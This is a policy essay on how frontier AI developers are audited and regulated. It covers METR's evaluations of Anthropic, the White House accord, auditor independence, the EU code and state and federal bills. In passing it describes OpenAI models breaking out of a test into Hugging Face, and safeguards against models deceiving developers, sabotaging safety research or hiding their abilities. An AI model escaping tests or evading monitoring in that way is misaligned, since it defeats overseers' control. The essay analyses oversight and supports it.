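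That sentence may have been literally true. METR's rough guess was that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double. A reader of the August report could still greatly underestimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. An auditor who looked only for false statements could have missed this.

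Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning very far. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. This project's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

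This reason is plausible, and it would apply to almost any evidence about why a developer is speeding up. The redactions that protect Anthropic's secrets would also hide a mistake by METR. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. A second evaluator with the same access could check the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full version.

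The October agreement is stricter about what Anthropic may remove, so METR's first report under it will be a better test. But model architecture is one of the protected categories, and an explanation of faster progress could easily involve it.

### After a bad finding

Neither company's evaluators can stop a training run or block a release. They can report what they find to the company and then, within the limits on publication, to the public.

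Outside review has worked at least once. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then reviewed Anthropic's planned changes and said it would publish a further review if the final text differed in ways that mattered, which gave Anthropic a reason to fix the argument. But a better argument doesn't make the model safer unless the company also changes what it does. Six months later, METR also found fault with the same section of the next report.

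The correction also came late. METR's review appeared nearly 12 weeks after news of the August report, and METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the meantime. If progress had doubled in speed, those 12 weeks would have brought about as much progress as 24 weeks at the old pace. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, though it cited its expectations about future models as the reason.

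Outside testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which OpenAI has since widened.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement with President Trump that includes a promise of outside audits. News reports call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI, or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

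Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

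The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It also doesn't bind developers that haven't signed, which could be a serious gap if a new company catches up with the leaders.

A public promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the government can use this power to hold the signatories to their commitments. The argument is stronger because the companies wrote that they wanted to build trust "with customers and the public".

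The FTC could fairly easily prove deception if a company told customers that it had an outside auditor and never appointed one. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word or name anyone to judge it. For a first deception, the commission usually obtains an order and can fine the company only if it later breaks that order.

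The commission would also have to choose to bring the case. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, and Duball notes that he left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse. State attorneys general enforce similar laws of their own and don't answer to the president. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October over how it had marketed ChatGPT. California sued the company in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Consumer law can therefore probably force the signatories to have the four layers, but it is poorly suited to ensuring that those layers are good.

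OpenAI counts its four embedded assessments towards the accord, but they fit it only partly. The accord's auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, but as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest match may be METR's broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on its scope when OpenAI announced the programme.

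### What an auditor can't supply

Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This is much easier to assess than whether the controls are strong enough.

Suppose a company requires staff to review every severe alert within 30 minutes. An auditor picks 300 of these alerts at random and finds that staff met the deadline every time. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, fewer than about 1% of all severe alerts were late, so the control operates as intended. But if the monitor raises an alert for only half of the dangerous things the models do, the company would pass this audit while missing the other half.

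A good auditor would measure the miss rate too. Somebody would then have to decide whether 50%, 10% or 1% was acceptable, and the auditor has no special authority to do that. Financial auditors face less of this problem because they check a company's accounts against standards that someone else has written. SaferAI graded twelve AI companies' frameworks in 2025 and found no measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse in any of them.

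Auditing companies against their own frameworks could make the frameworks worse. If customers and courts start to treat a clean audit as proof that a company took proper care, its lawyers will have another reason to prefer vague promises, which are hard to break.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how a numerical threshold helps an evaluator. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling in the pace of progress, so METR's estimate of about two could be compared with it directly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 was too wide to settle the question, but people could at least argue about whether Anthropic was above or below its published threshold, which they can't do with a promise of "robust" controls.

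Evaluators can also collect the measurements that a standard would need. OpenAI argues in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that outside evaluators should disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities and how they validated the results. If evaluators reported monitors' miss rates with these details at five companies, a regulator would learn how low a miss rate the best monitor can achieve, but would still have to decide whether that was low enough.

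### Independence, pay and a small pool of experts

The signatories choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute considers this an advantage, because companies can hire whoever is most competent without waiting for a government licence. Experts who spoke to Reuters saw it as a threat to independence.

The history of financial auditing supports the second view. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. It approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect auditors. The White House accord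 has a committee of directors but neither of the other two protections.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives more direct evidence, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The usual auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the readings checked again. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Factory smoke is easier to measure than a model's intentions, so an auditor of AI systems who wanted to please a client could more easily slant the findings.

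METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for this work. Donations fund it, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its other research. A company that disliked a report could decide not to invite METR back. METR's public criticism of Anthropic suggests that this risk hasn't silenced it, though outsiders can't see which criticisms an evaluator withheld to avoid a dispute.

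Goodfire's position is closer to Andersen's, because it will help OpenAI improve its models as well as publish findings about them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives. An evaluator that its client might buy has a conflict of interest even if it behaves perfectly. The reported price was about 70 times what METR had raised, which gives some idea of how much more the companies can pay for the same kind of expert.

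Few organisations can do this work. One of them, METR, has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If its methods miss a problem, that problem may go undetected at several companies. Having so few auditors also makes it hard to punish bad ones. After Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms were left, so regulators have had good reason to avoid losing another.

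Each evaluator is also another place secrets can leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes attackers got no sensitive information in either incident. But a thief who can't break into Anthropic may find it easier to break into a nonprofit, so evaluators with deep access need security that small organisations will struggle to afford.

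### Private verifiers or government inspectors

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the government's handling of Claude Fable 5, has proposed that private bodies, rather than officials, write the missing standard. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that governments license and oversee these bodies, which would set safety standards and certify developers against them. Developers would join voluntarily, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

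Private bodies can pay specialists more than a government agency can, and they can revise a technical standard in weeks. Several of them could try different approaches, which is useful when nobody knows the right one. Developers would also have a reason to accept a demanding standard, since they would get something valuable in return.

The danger is that the bodies would compete for clients by being lenient. Bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many of the mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Ball proposes government oversight to prevent this, but officials would need to recognise a weak standard, and Ball himself has complained that senior officials have little experience with frontier AI. The proposal could still work, because recognising a weak standard is easier than writing a strong one. The protection from lawsuits is harder to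 defend, because if a certified standard turned out to be too weak, the people harmed would lose a claim against the developer that had followed it.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but those examiners have legal authority. They can demand documents, compare one bank with another and start proceedings that force a bank to change. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. Bills in Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies without needing the companies' invitation.

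Inspectors with legal powers don't always use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. AI inspectors would also work for an administration that may be in a dispute with the company they inspect, as it was with Anthropic when it restricted Fable 5.

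A regulator could combine the two approaches by assigning private evaluators to companies and paying them from a fee on all developers, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. If five companies equally split a cost of $100 million a year, each would pay $20 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales. Unlike METR or Apollo, the regulator could also order a company to act on the evaluators' findings.

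## Writing safeguards into law: the European code and American statutes and bills

A regulator can order a developer to improve its safeguards only if the law gives officials a way to tell that the safeguards are inadequate. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models without knowing which safeguards work best, and all three let the developer write most of the standard. European officials may be able to reject a weak standard, while Californian officials can only hold a developer to the one it wrote. Two of the three main proposals in Congress would instead have the government decide whether safeguards are adequate.

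### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, risks of large-scale harm to health, safety or society). It presumes that a model carries such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act doesn't list the protections a developer must use. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Their account of the nine months they spent on its safety and security chapter is published on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. The Commission calls the code voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

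A developer that signs the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) first identifies its model's systemic risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer then estimates each risk and compares the estimate with acceptance criteria it has already set. These criteria must be measurable and based on what the model can do, but the developer chooses how much risk to accept, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The developer should release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

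The developer must also apply "appropriate" safeguards. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists examples from the code, such as filtering training data, changing the model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. Before putting the model on the market, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks it found and what it did about them.

Suppose two developers test how much their models help novices with a practical biology task, and each has set a measurable limit in advance. One accepts any model that raises the novices' success rate by less than 10 percentage points, and the other accepts any increase below 30. If both measure an increase of 20 points, the stricter company has to add safeguards or hold its model back, while the other can release its model as it is.

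Fixing the criteria in advance should stop a company from tolerating more risk once it has a model to sell, but only if the criteria are hard to change. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A signatory that did this today would have to send the AI Office the new version and the reasons for the change, but wouldn't need permission.

The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, so its refusal mainly affects how it proves compliance.

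Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. By early December it had used only the mildest of these powers, requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, not the company's own framework, so in principle the AI Office could find that a developer had followed its own criteria exactly and still broken the law because they were too loose. Nobody knows yet whether officials would be willing to make that finding or whether a court would back them. Officials would have to explain why 30 points was too high, and they have no agreed figure to cite either.

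### California's move from reasonable care to published promises

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have left more to the courts. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, at a cost of at least $100 million. Developers' main duties, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan describe them in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), would have been to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer's failure to take care led to such a harm, the state attorney general could have sued for damages. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would also have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk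 of catastrophe.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that developers couldn't know what the bill required of them. In Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (2024), he predicted that the bill would lead to legal fees without making AI safer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

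After the veto, state legislators turned from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most of the duties in California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold. These companies must report critical incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law doesn't penalize them if the framework is weak.

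This partly answers Ng's objection, because a developer can find out what it must do by reading its own document. But SB 53 does not have someone outside the company judge whether its care was good enough, as SB 1047 would have.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

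Under the amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers and report each year.

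The two laws share most of their key definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. In both, for instance, a catastrophe has to arise from a single incident. The shared definitions save developers from preparing two different sets of documents, but they also mean that a gap in one law is likely to exist in the other. A hundred separate thefts that a model helped cause might not count as a catastrophe under either law, even if the total loss were enormous.

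The new office may be New York's most useful addition. An attorney general has many other cases and may hear of a problem only when somebody complains, whereas staff who read every framework can compare companies' promises. But the staff have no power to demand a better framework, so they can do little about a poor one except describe it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as the first launch the company was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow the release of a High-capability model without safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

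Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law. Fortune reports that the framework required safeguards for models with high hacking ability, to prevent the models themselves from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI had added protections that make it harder for criminals to use the model. Its *Cyber Safety* lists classifiers that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2, and training that teaches the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. These protections do much less about a model that misbehaves when no criminal is involved, which was the subject of the complaint.

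OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model with high hacking ability could also work independently for long periods, and OpenAI didn't think this model could.

The dispute exposes a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own promises. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what the unclear part meant, and published its interpretation with the product the rule covered. That interpretation may be correct. But if a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day, the duty to follow the framework restricts it very little. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so the Midas Project couldn't ask a court to choose between the two readings.

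SB 53 did make the complaint more serious, because it was now an allegation of lawbreaking. A year earlier, OpenAI could have treated it as a matter of reputation, but now the company had to explain its reading in public. The subject of the complaint also proved important in July, when other OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. The disputed safeguards were meant to address that kind of behaviour.

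Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy in the policyholder's favor, because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer. If legislators applied this rule to safety frameworks, developers could no longer protect themselves by being vague, though some would respond by promising less. To prevent that, the law would also need a minimum standard that companies can't write themselves.

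On 18 November, Governor Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations that California, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also recommended cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also contained a shutdown requirement. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December, acts on them.

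### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three main proposals for frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
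|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who sets the safety standard | No binding federal standard | The regulator, by granting or refusing approval | The government |
| Who tests the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Not required, but models must meet the standard |
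| New liability to people harmed | None reported | None reported | Yes, for a model's unintended actions |

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It would have had the government license organisations to assess developers, with duties that depended on a company's revenue and resources. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, describes the bill's single public standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Competing verifiers would have worked out how to test whether developers met that standard, and the government could have revoked the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. The bill left "adequate" undefined, so the decision about what was adequate would have moved from developers to verifiers.

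Under that version, the commerce secretary could have suspended a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even Fathom, which supports the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. An official with only an emergency power can't act on a moderate flaw without exaggerating it.

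The bill's July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision of 19 November would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). At the end of November, Trahan had published only a summary of the revision, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

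Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Since June, officials have negotiated the release of some models one at a time, under an executive order that disclaims mandatory licensing.

The SAFE AI Act has the broadest reach. It would have outside evaluators test models before a company used them internally, which could have led to outside testing of OpenAI's unreleased prototype before it attacked Hugging Face. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities and require that people keep overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

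Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, models would advance as much in that time as they previously did in about three years. The commerce secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could halt models without an agreed standard for when to do so. Fable 5's withdrawal in June happened under much the same conditions.

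Small choices in how a law defines its terms can exclude the case that prompted it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident and would set fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had never released.

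The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which FRONTIER grew, avoided one such gap. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, unlike the state laws, the draft didn't require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident, so developers would have had to report some near misses. However, the draft left out the state laws' category for incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

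None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two have none.

### When publishing is all the law requires

Disclosure rules require less knowledge from legislators than any other kind, which helps explain why they passed first. They also produce information that any later standard would need. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, even though politicians in several countries have turned against stricter rules.

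The weakness of disclosure is that people can learn that a developer is careless and still have no way to stop it. Disclosure can work through the market for ordinary products, since customers who read about a dangerous car can buy another, but the victims of an attack made with an AI model may never have been its customers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards set by the federal government.

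Huijts warns that an agreement among developers on a common standard might break European competition law if it restricted innovation or put new competitors at a disadvantage, though he thinks carefully structured talks on safety could be lawful. A standard set by legislators would largely avoid this problem.

Industry groups worry more about how many sets of rules companies must follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it tax revenue from faster use of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most AI laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted only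 three state laws on frontier developers. A company can comply with three similar laws fairly cheaply, so the cost argument is much stronger against state AI laws as a whole than against these three.

### Leaving the question to a jury

Ng's complaint about uncertainty applies to any duty of care. Doctors and drivers face the same uncertainty, but they have long experience of what careful people do. Frontier developers have only a few years of such experience and a handful of competitors to compare themselves with.

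One advantage of a duty of care is that it can hold a company responsible even when its whole industry is careless. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs at the time didn't carry radios, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't defend a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors lacked it too. Several company frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weaker, and those clauses would be a poor defence in court.

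The more serious problem with a duty of care is that a jury usually decides what was reasonable after people have been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit still influences decisions beforehand, but it has the least influence on small companies with little to lose and on companies that think a disaster is very unlikely.

The SAFE AI Act's liability provisions could avoid Ng's objection if the final text makes developers pay whether or not they were careless. A court would have to decide what the model did and what damage followed, but not which safeguard a careful company would have chosen. A developer that expected to pay for every break-in by its models would have a reason to find the best protection itself. This rule suits an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits less well when a user deliberately gets a model's help with a weapon, because the harm then comes from a person's intended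 act.

### Permission before release

Licensing deals with the timing problem, because officials decide before the public can use the model. OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. The greatest danger of licensing is that a government can use it to reward friends and punish critics, and the events of 2026 make this more than theoretical. The administration that took Fable 5 offline was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on the model, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

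Officials used export powers to restrict Fable 5 without a licensing law, so passing one would not necessarily make political misuse easier. A law with written criteria, reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal to a court would give a company more protection than it had in June. If the law instead left the standard to an official's judgement, it would mostly make the existing power more secure.

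Delay is easier to limit. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Officials then couldn't block a model by doing nothing. But an agency short of staff would approve some models by default, probably including the most complicated ones, which take longest to examine.

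Licensing standards can also become outdated after an agency writes them. If a rule required a classifier that blocks 99% of known jailbreaks, a developer could pass by training on last year's attacks, and a better safeguard that worked differently might not count until the rule changed. Fathom's competing verifiers could revise their methods without waiting for Congress, but like Ball's private bodies, they would need officials who can recognise a weak standard.

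### Regulating the company and not each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators have also been choosing the wrong thing to regulate. Most proposals apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, a measure that becomes less useful over time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover much smaller developers. A system's abilities also increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power it uses while running, so a dangerous system could stay below the threshold.

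One proposal is a law that applies to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. In the United States this would cover perhaps five to ten firms. Start-ups would be exempt without having to measure anything, which answers much of the objection about cost to small companies. The law could also cover activities that aren't tied to a single model, such as protecting secret research methods or watching for employees who sabotage safety systems. It would cover an internal prototype from the day the company began work on it, so officials wouldn't have to argue about whether it had been released.

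The main objection to a spending threshold is that a small company can build something dangerous. A specialist with a modest budget might train a model for designing viruses, or take an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The threshold would miss both, and also a foreign developer whose weights anyone can download. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim their approach should replace every other kind of regulation, and a law could add a separate rule for biological models of any size. A large company might also split its research among several legal entities, so the threshold would have to count affiliated companies' spending together.

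California and New York already combine the two approaches by applying most of their duties only to companies with both a large model and high revenue. This exempts small firms, but it also exempts a rich company whose best model falls just under the computing threshold.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a much more sweeping version. Under Representative Jayapal's framework, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller companies would need a charter from a new agency. The charters would come up for renewal every ten years. Both of licensing's main problems would be severe, because members of Congress would vote on individual companies and even a start-up would need permission. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that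 trained its own model would need a charter.

Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid most of these difficulties by leaving open what covered companies would have to do. Their proposal would work with a duty to publish a framework or with much stricter requirements. Legislators could use it to decide which companies a regulator should watch, but they would still have to decide how much residual risk to allow those companies.
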